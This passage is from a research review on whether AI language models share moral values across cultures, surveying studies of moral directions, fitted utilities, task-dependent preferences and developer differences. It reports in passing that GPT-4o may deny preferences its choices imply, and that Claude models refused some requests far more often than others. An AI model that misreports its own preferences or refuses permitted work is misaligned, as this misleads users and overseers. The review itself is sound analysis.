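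None of these studies was designed to test moral content. Their evidence comes mainly from pictures with captions and videos with descriptions, and models' agreement about which photographs resemble one another is weak evidence that they agree about mercy and justice.

### Moral directions inside models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for moral concepts in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each before and after post-training (14 in all). They used the older list of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity). They had about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and another 200 about breaches of ordinary social conventions.

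They found a direction for care by averaging a model's representations of the care scenarios and subtracting its average for the others. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for care and (1, 1) for everything else. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes care from everything else. A new text with the representation (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 for care. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

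Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, giving the models only the text. Even before post-training, all seven models separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts on all five foundations, so learning to predict text was enough to produce the distinctions. The separation was often modest. The researchers report that a labelled post would outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% for guessing. They reported results from the layer with the best separation for each foundation, and choosing the best of many layers can exaggerate a result, as it did for CKA.

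They then added one of the directions to a model's representation, or subtracted it, while the model answered the MFQ-2 questionnaire. Adding the care direction raised the model's care score and subtracting it lowered the score, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Similar interventions worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The changes carried over to Schwartz's portraits and to a question about political ideology. So these directions affect what the models say, and don't merely accompany moral language. The experiment doesn't show how much weight a model gives care when nobody intervenes.

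Post-training affected the directions differently across model families. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in the Mistral model, but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. It also made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to interventions and a Llama model more than three times as responsive. Models that distinguish the same moral concepts can therefore differ in how strongly those concepts affect their answers.

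Yu and colleagues see the five directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations rather than only harm. This conclusion is too strong, because they found five directions after sorting the scenarios into five groups. If they had sorted the same scenarios by whether they happen at home, at work or in the street, they would probably have found directions for those too. GPT-5-mini also produced most of the scenarios by expanding an original set of 130, although people checked its work. Because the researchers compared each model with human labels, their results show that the models draw similar distinctions, but not that they arrange the foundations in the same way.

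### A map of values in 25 languages

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) mapped the values expressed in language models' answers, without examining the models' internal workings. They took 87 values from existing surveys and theories, including Schwartz's, and had language models write questions about them, such as whether to put one's own needs or the community's first. They asked models 4,296 questions, each in five wordings, in up to 25 languages, then translated the questions and answers into English so that an answer could not be identified by its language.

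They then trained a smaller network, UniVaR, to give similar representations to answers from the same model in the same language, and different representations to all others. They tested whether these representations could be used to identify which of 127 combinations of model and language an answer came from. UniVaR was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the best general-purpose representation and 0.8% for guessing. On questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%.

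Cahyawijaya and colleagues take this fall as a sign that UniVaR responds to values and only slightly to style. That may be right, but UniVaR was trained only on answers about values, so it could have learned to recognize stylistic habits that don't appear in computer code.

On the resulting map, answers in the same language tended to cluster even when they came from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were close to one another, as were German, French and Spanish, and Arabic, Indonesian and Malay. English was some distance from the other Western European languages, as English-speaking countries are on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

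The distances between languages are hard to interpret because UniVaR's training treated ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as having different values from the start. Even if their values had been identical, the network would have been trained to separate their answers by any difference it could detect. The clustering of different models in the same language is more informative, because it appeared even though the training pushed those answers apart too. Translation could also explain this clustering, since all the Korean answers, for example, went through the same translation system and could have picked up the same quirks. Cahyawijaya and colleagues checked for traces of translation and found little effect.

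If the clusters reflect values, models from different developers have become more alike within each language than across languages. They would represent the differences between cultures in similar ways, but would not share a single set of values.

### Fitting utilities to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of whether models prefer the same things. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and they saw each pair of outcomes in both orders.

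To turn these choices into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies randomly around an average. If *μ* is the average and *σ* the standard deviation, the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose the averages are 2 for curing a disease and 1 for receiving some money, and each variance (*σ*²) is 0.5. The model should then choose the cure with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit all the choices together.

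The fit was better for more capable models. Their preferences were also less often circular, meaning that a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal representations, more accurately in larger models, so at least some of what a model prefers seems to be encoded inside it.

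More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data causes it. Measured similarity can also rise because models' answers become less random. Suppose two models have exactly the same underlying preferences, but half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities is random. Their utilities will have a correlation of only 0.5. If the random share falls to a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9, although their preferences haven't changed. Larger models did answer more consistently, so some of them may have become more alike mainly for this reason.

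The method can also confuse strong preferences with reliable ones. A model that always takes $101 over $100 gives perfectly reliable answers about a trivial difference. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking about gambles. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't mark two options as incomparable. If it chose law and music equally often, the method would treat them as equally good.

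Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to a model's utility for saving *N* people in each country. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, while *b* is 1 for country X and 3.3 for country Y. Saving one person in Y then has a utility of 3.3. Saving ten people in X has the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3. In the study, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly.

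Rates like this are sensitive to small changes. If *b* for country Y rose from 3.3 to 4, the rate would double from ten lives to twenty.

### The same choice in an essay and on Reddit

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's utilities stay the same across different kinds of work. Five models chose between pairs of outcomes, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason before choosing. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, AI's power, the models' own survival and world events.

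The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Both results can hold because two rankings can be highly correlated and still differ in many places. If you split a ranking of 50 outcomes into ten consecutive groups of five and reverse the order within each group, the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.98 with the old one. Nearly any list that ranges from curing Alzheimer's to nuclear war will produce high correlations, between tasks or between models.

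Most of the instability was in rankings of animals, human lives and the model's own survival. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed substantially. The highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest for a typical pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the lowest for human life against large sums of money. They calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, taking "no change" as zero, while Mazeika and colleagues used curves to find equivalent numbers of lives. In the example with countries X and Y, raising *b* from 3.3 to 4 doubles the rate in lives but raises the ratio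 of utilities for saving one person by only about a fifth. So we can't infer from the 2.47 figure how far GPT-4o's rate for American and Japanese lives would move.

The changes weren't just noise. In a related experiment, the models compared 15 countries on matters such as democracy, life expectancy and which had "better vibes". For one Llama model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how much randomness the model used. All five models also shifted in the same direction, favouring countries of the Global South more when writing a video script and those of the Global North more when they had no task. Different models' preferences may thus change with the task in similar ways, so a study that uses only one kind of prompt could mistake a shared response to the prompt for a shared value.

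### Differences between developers

A test that concentrates on hard choices gives a different picture from one that covers a wide range of topics. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and put them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one request, an internet company that serves rich cities and poor villages asks whether to charge the villages less. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices, citing fairness, while GPT-4.1 stressed profit.

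Zhang and colleagues scored each response from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. At least two of the 12 models differed meaningfully in more than 220,000 of the scenarios. Most models could still have agreed in most scenarios, because 12 models make 66 pairs and only one pair has to differ for a scenario to count. If each pair differed independently in only 2% of scenarios, at least one pair would differ in about 74% of them. Real pairs aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. The disagreement is clearer in the more than 70,000 scenarios where some models favoured a value and others opposed it.

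In the scenarios where models disagreed most, some of the values they expressed differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok emphasized emotional depth more. Other values, including social equity and business effectiveness, showed no clear pattern by company, and models from the same company sometimes disagreed.

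Written principles may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes and trains its models to follow. All five broke at least one of its principles 5 to 13 times more often in scenarios with high disagreement. Many of these scenarios exposed conflicts within the specification, for example between assuming that users mean well and avoiding harm. When a developer's principles conflict, its models may resolve the conflict differently. But the three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately. Zhang and colleagues also caution that training data and other parts of training could produce the differences too.

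The test is biased towards one company's view of values. The researchers drew the values from the same list of Claude's values that Anthropic's four-axis study started with, and they mainly used Claude models to score the responses. A value that other models often express but Claude rarely does would seldom appear in the test. Because the researchers chose difficult scenarios, the results can't show how often the models would disagree about ordinary requests.

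All 12 models were more likely to refuse requests that involved a risk of child grooming, but Claude models refused other requests up to seven times as often as some models did. When they refused, Claude models usually explained their concerns and suggested an alternative, while OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline without giving a reason.

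## What evidence would show that AI models have found values common to all cultures?

Agreement between AI models is good evidence of a value common to all cultures only if the models would be unlikely to agree without one. For example, AI models refuse to help with child grooming. They may have learned to do so because nearly every culture condemns it, but AI companies also train them to refuse such requests, and would probably do so whatever other cultures thought.

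### How much agreement is worth

Suppose someone gives even odds to two explanations of a moral verdict. On one, the cultures whose texts the models read share a value, and the models picked it up. On the other, the cultures don't share it, and any agreement comes from something the models have in common. If the first predicts agreement with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, then after seeing the models agree, the probability of a shared value is

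0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The agreement raises the probability only from 50% to 53%. If the models had learned from independent texts, and would agree by chance only a fifth of the time, the probability would rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

| Chance of agreement without a shared value | Probability of a shared value if models agree | Probability if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
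| 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 11% |

If ten models agreed with a verdict and each counted as independent evidence, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability would rise to about 76%. But if all ten learned the verdict from the same web pages, their agreement provides little more evidence than one model would.

These probabilities are invented, but studies of factual questions suggest that models often agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If their errors had been independent and every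 question equally hard, each model would have had to be wrong about 49% of the time to produce that many shared errors.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.60–0.69 after allowing for extreme values. Faults in the answer key explained little of this, but similar training text and the way the questions were built could have contributed. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than between families, so choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent.

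Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so researchers could easily mistake an error that models share for a shared insight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models made more similar errors. It is therefore risky to conclude from greater agreement among more capable models that they are finding the right values.

### Rival explanations

Six other explanations could account for models agreeing about values. Each predicts something that a genuinely shared value would not.

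| Explanation | What researchers would see if it were the cause |
|---|---|
| Overlapping text | Agreement falls when the models learn from separate texts |
| Translation | Agreement falls when people write the questions in each language and no model has trained on matching translations |
| Mostly English data | Verdicts move away from English ones as the share of English text falls |
| Similar post-training | The models disagree before post-training and agree after it |
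| Training on another model's output | The models also share odd phrases and arbitrary mistakes |
| A coarse scale | Agreement falls when the answers allow finer distinctions |

Several of these causes can operate at once, so the agreement may persist after one is removed. A study that removes the English text but keeps the same post-training therefore tests little.

Shared arbitrary mistakes are useful evidence of copying because no theory of convergence predicts them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two of the Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which is unsurprising because one was built from the other. If two supposedly unrelated models matched this closely on factual errors, their agreement about justice would be weak evidence that they had found values common to all cultures.

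A coarse scale can hide differences in values. Suppose two models judge 100 lies as acceptable or unacceptable, and each accepts five. They will agree on at least 90, even if they accept completely different lies. One might accept lies that protect a friend, while the other accepts lies that protect the state. We learn more about their values from these exceptions than from the 90 lies both reject.

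### An early test in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues compared separate models for Arabic, Czech, English, German and Mandarin, along with one multilingual model. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?", found the direction in which the models' representations of these questions varied most, and used it as a scale from bad to good.

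The five single-language models gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between languages. This similarity may not show convergence from separate texts, because the researchers had machine-translated the verbs and questions from English and had given every model extra training on versions of one English data set, about whether one sentence follows from another. For the English, Czech and German models, this training raised the correlations between their scores and people's judgements from near zero (−0.13 to 0.10) to between 0.81 and 0.86. The training wasn't about morality, so it may only have made existing moral distinctions easier to read, but all five models still shared it.

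Training on matching translations had a clearer effect. An earlier report, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), found correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between moral scores in different languages in a model trained partly on such sentences. Its developers had trained it to represent a sentence and its translation almost identically, so it would tend to give both the same moral score even if speakers of the two languages disagreed. Hämmerl and colleagues concluded in the later paper that this kind of training more or less removes cultural differences.

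English may have influenced the multilingual model too. Its German and Chinese scores were closer to its English scores than the separate models' were, though its Czech scores were slightly further away. It also gave a positive score to the German phrase *pures Gift* ("pure poison"), probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift".

None of the models reproduced the average pattern of people's answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. These are old, small models that often handled negation incorrectly, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The study is more useful as an example of the many ways agreement can pass from one language to another.

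### Models that have read different things

Modern models are poor subjects for a test of independence. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that they are all related, because their developers trained them on the web or on the output of models that had learned from it. Levine and colleagues instead trained talkie-1930 from scratch on English text from before 1931. Other researchers have built similar models:

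- Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library, to train TypewriterLM.
- Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, used 12,262 books in Classical Chinese, selected as written before 1840.
- Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly periodicals.
- *Goldfish* (2024) provides separate models for 350 languages, which makes it the broadest collection, though without a historical cutoff.

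Keeping modern influences out of a model is difficult. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Some known modern influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Facts about the Second World War; Claude judged its answers in post-training |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Claude wrote questions for its post-training |
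| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 2,741 notes by a medical book's 1924 editor |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 3.1 billion words | Polish translations of Proust from the late 1930s |

Post-training can noticeably change how a model answers. An early version of talkie answered in the style of a modern web list after post-training. To test values, it would be better to use these models before post-training and have them complete sentences.

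Luo, Liu and Kocur focused on language ability and on whether their models kept to their periods. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came closest to a moral comparison in *Time Machine Experiments*. As part of a study of how talking to a model of the past changes people's view of the past, they compared talkie with GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions, on subjects including contraception, the death penalty, same-sex relations and married women's paid work. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, which the models completed with a verdict and a reason.

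The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the 12. Talkie's answers, for example, included a defence of hitting a misbehaving child, on the grounds that it prevents worse behaviour, and a claim that racial differences damage the harmony of a marriage. So models trained on English can give very different moral answers when their texts come from different periods. This is evidence against the idea that any model will end up with the same values once it has been trained on enough text.

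But ten out of 12 isn't an estimate of how much the two models disagree in general. Yakura and colleagues wanted contested subjects, and drew some questions from issues on which American opinion had changed a great deal. Questions about betraying friends or torturing children for fun might have produced agreement on nearly everything. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose between a positive and a negative verdict. This would have turned some hesitation into disagreement.

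It is also unclear how well talkie represents opinion in 1930. On five of eight questions, its verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll, but coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls are more recent than talkie's texts, though, so a mismatch may reflect a change in opinion. Yakura and colleagues call such a model an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and warn against treating it as a sample of the population.

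GPT-5.5 and talkie differ in size and training method as well as in training text. A fairer comparison would use talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture as talkie and was trained on the same amount of text, but from the modern web. If its answers to the 12 questions matched GPT-5.5's, the difference between GPT-5.5 and talkie would likely come from the training text. If they matched talkie's, the difference would probably come from GPT-5.5's size or post-training.

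### Why separate texts aren't enough

Models trained on less text are usually less capable, and a model that misreads a dilemma may give answers that look like moral disagreement. On an easy set of multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% and talkie 56%, while a modern model smaller than either scored 77%. The problem is worse for languages with little available text. *Goldfish* had only about eight megabytes of text in Kikuyu, a Kenyan language with millions of speakers. That is roughly the length of 15 or 20 novels, which is too little to expect a model trained on it to weigh mercy against justice.

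The writers are also a narrow group. Most people in nineteenth-century Poland or China published nothing, and libraries preserved only some of what others wrote. If models trained on Polish newspapers and Chinese classics both produced the claim that servants should obey their masters, the claim might reflect a view common among masters. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements, and a prejudice printed in many countries could also be mistaken for a shared value.

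Separate collections of text can also share sources, which is Galton's problem again. The English and Polish writers shared the Bible and the Greek and Roman classics. The Chinese collection looks more independent, but about 14% of its characters came from Buddhist and Daoist canons before Liu reduced their weight for training. Many Buddhist scriptures came from India. If most of the text in a small language is a translation of the Bible, a model trained on it may agree with a model trained on English text for that reason alone.

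Even so, agreement between Lüshi-1840 and TypewriterLM on a detailed moral question would be more informative than agreement among ten current chatbots, if both models understood the question. Disagreement could reflect the models' different periods, 1840 and 1913, as well as cultural differences between China and the English-speaking world.

### A stronger test

A good test would begin by having people in each culture write cases about things that matter to them, such as a debt to a cousin or work on a holy day, without seeing the cases from elsewhere. This is because translating one list into every language can only reveal agreement about subjects its writers thought of. The people chosen in each culture should vary in age, sex and social position, because the most educated members of two cultures may have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

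Researchers would choose the scales, and decide how much agreement counts as success, before any model answered. Otherwise they could keep trying scales until one showed agreement. If they tried 20 unrelated scales, each with a 5% chance of showing agreement by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

The researchers also have to match up cases that were written separately. Perhaps failing to repay a cousin in one culture corresponds to missing a burial in another, because both break a duty to kin. The researchers could build a mapping from half the cases and test it on the rest. Suppose it picks the right counterpart, out of four candidates, for 40 of the 50 cases used to build it but only 14 of 50 new ones. Guessing would get 12 or 13 right, so the mapping mostly fails to generalise to new cases. Yakura and colleagues suggest a similar check for a model of a single person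 or community, in which the model is trained on writings up to a certain date and tested on later ones.

Some test cases should be unfamiliar or extreme, because models with different values can agree on ordinary ones. Two models may both favor giving a patient painkillers, even if one gives most weight to suffering and the other to the patient's wishes. They would disagree if the patient was in agony but refused the drugs. Invented settings can help, but they don't remove the influence of training. A model asked whether settlers may enslave an intelligent species on another planet can't repeat an established verdict on that species, but its training data probably includes a great deal about slavery and plenty of science fiction.

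The models should also make choices with consequences, such as how to spend a limited budget or whose request to delay. What models say is right may not predict these choices, because they may answer differently when judging other people than when acting for a user. Researchers would need to repeat each choice with different wordings and roles.

Finally, members of each culture would judge the answers without knowing whether a model or a person wrote them. They should say whether they accept each verdict and whether people around them would give the same reasons. Accepting the verdict isn't enough, because readers in many countries preferred the morals GPT-4o wrote for stories to those people wrote. The test should also measure how much members of the same culture disagree with one another. If two Kenyans differ as much as a Kenyan and a Korean, the average Kenyan answer is a poor target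 for any model.

Several results would count against convergence:

- Models with separate training texts agree no more than chance would predict, even though they pass tests of understanding.
- Agreement appears only after post-training, or only among models that have learned from one another's output.
- The models agree on familiar cases but not on new ones.
- Agreement among the models is high, but many members of some cultures reject the shared verdicts.

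The last of these would be strong evidence that the models' values are not common to all cultures, though the models might still have converged on values of their own.

### Similar reasoning in six languages

Farid and colleagues conclude that the similar moral reasoning they found across languages can emerge from different, often local, texts. This claim can be checked against the list of rival explanations. Someone looking for universal values might cite the result, though Farid and colleagues don't say that the reasoning expresses such values.

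Overlapping training text remains a serious alternative explanation. The reasoning came from a Qwen model, but the researchers traced training text for OLMo-2, so the traces can't show which text Qwen learned from. Each model also handles all six languages with one network, so it can apply what it learned in English when it answers in Arabic. OLMo-2 is mainly an English model. Most of the matching pages for Arabic and Hindi answers were in those languages, but the ten pages that matched most often were mainly in English.

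Translation is a weaker explanation for part of the study, because one set of dilemmas came with judgements from native speakers of every language. Post-training is harder to rule out. The researchers told the models to reason step by step and found that the explanations went through similar stages, such as identifying the problem and applying an ethical theory. A model trained to write orderly explanations might do this in any language. Comparing Qwen's answers before and after post-training would help show whether post-training causes the similarity.

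Sorting the explanations by ethical theory also gives only a coarse scale, because two utilitarian explanations can differ on which consequences are good. A daughter's independence might be a benefit in one and a loss to her family in the other.

Farid and colleagues also compared models' choices with the moral foundations scores of the people who had judged the same dilemmas. Their scores for care did not significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no foundation did. If the models had found values that these communities share, the connection should be clearer, although misunderstood dilemmas could have obscured it. The similar explanations are therefore better evidence of a common style of moral argument than of common values.
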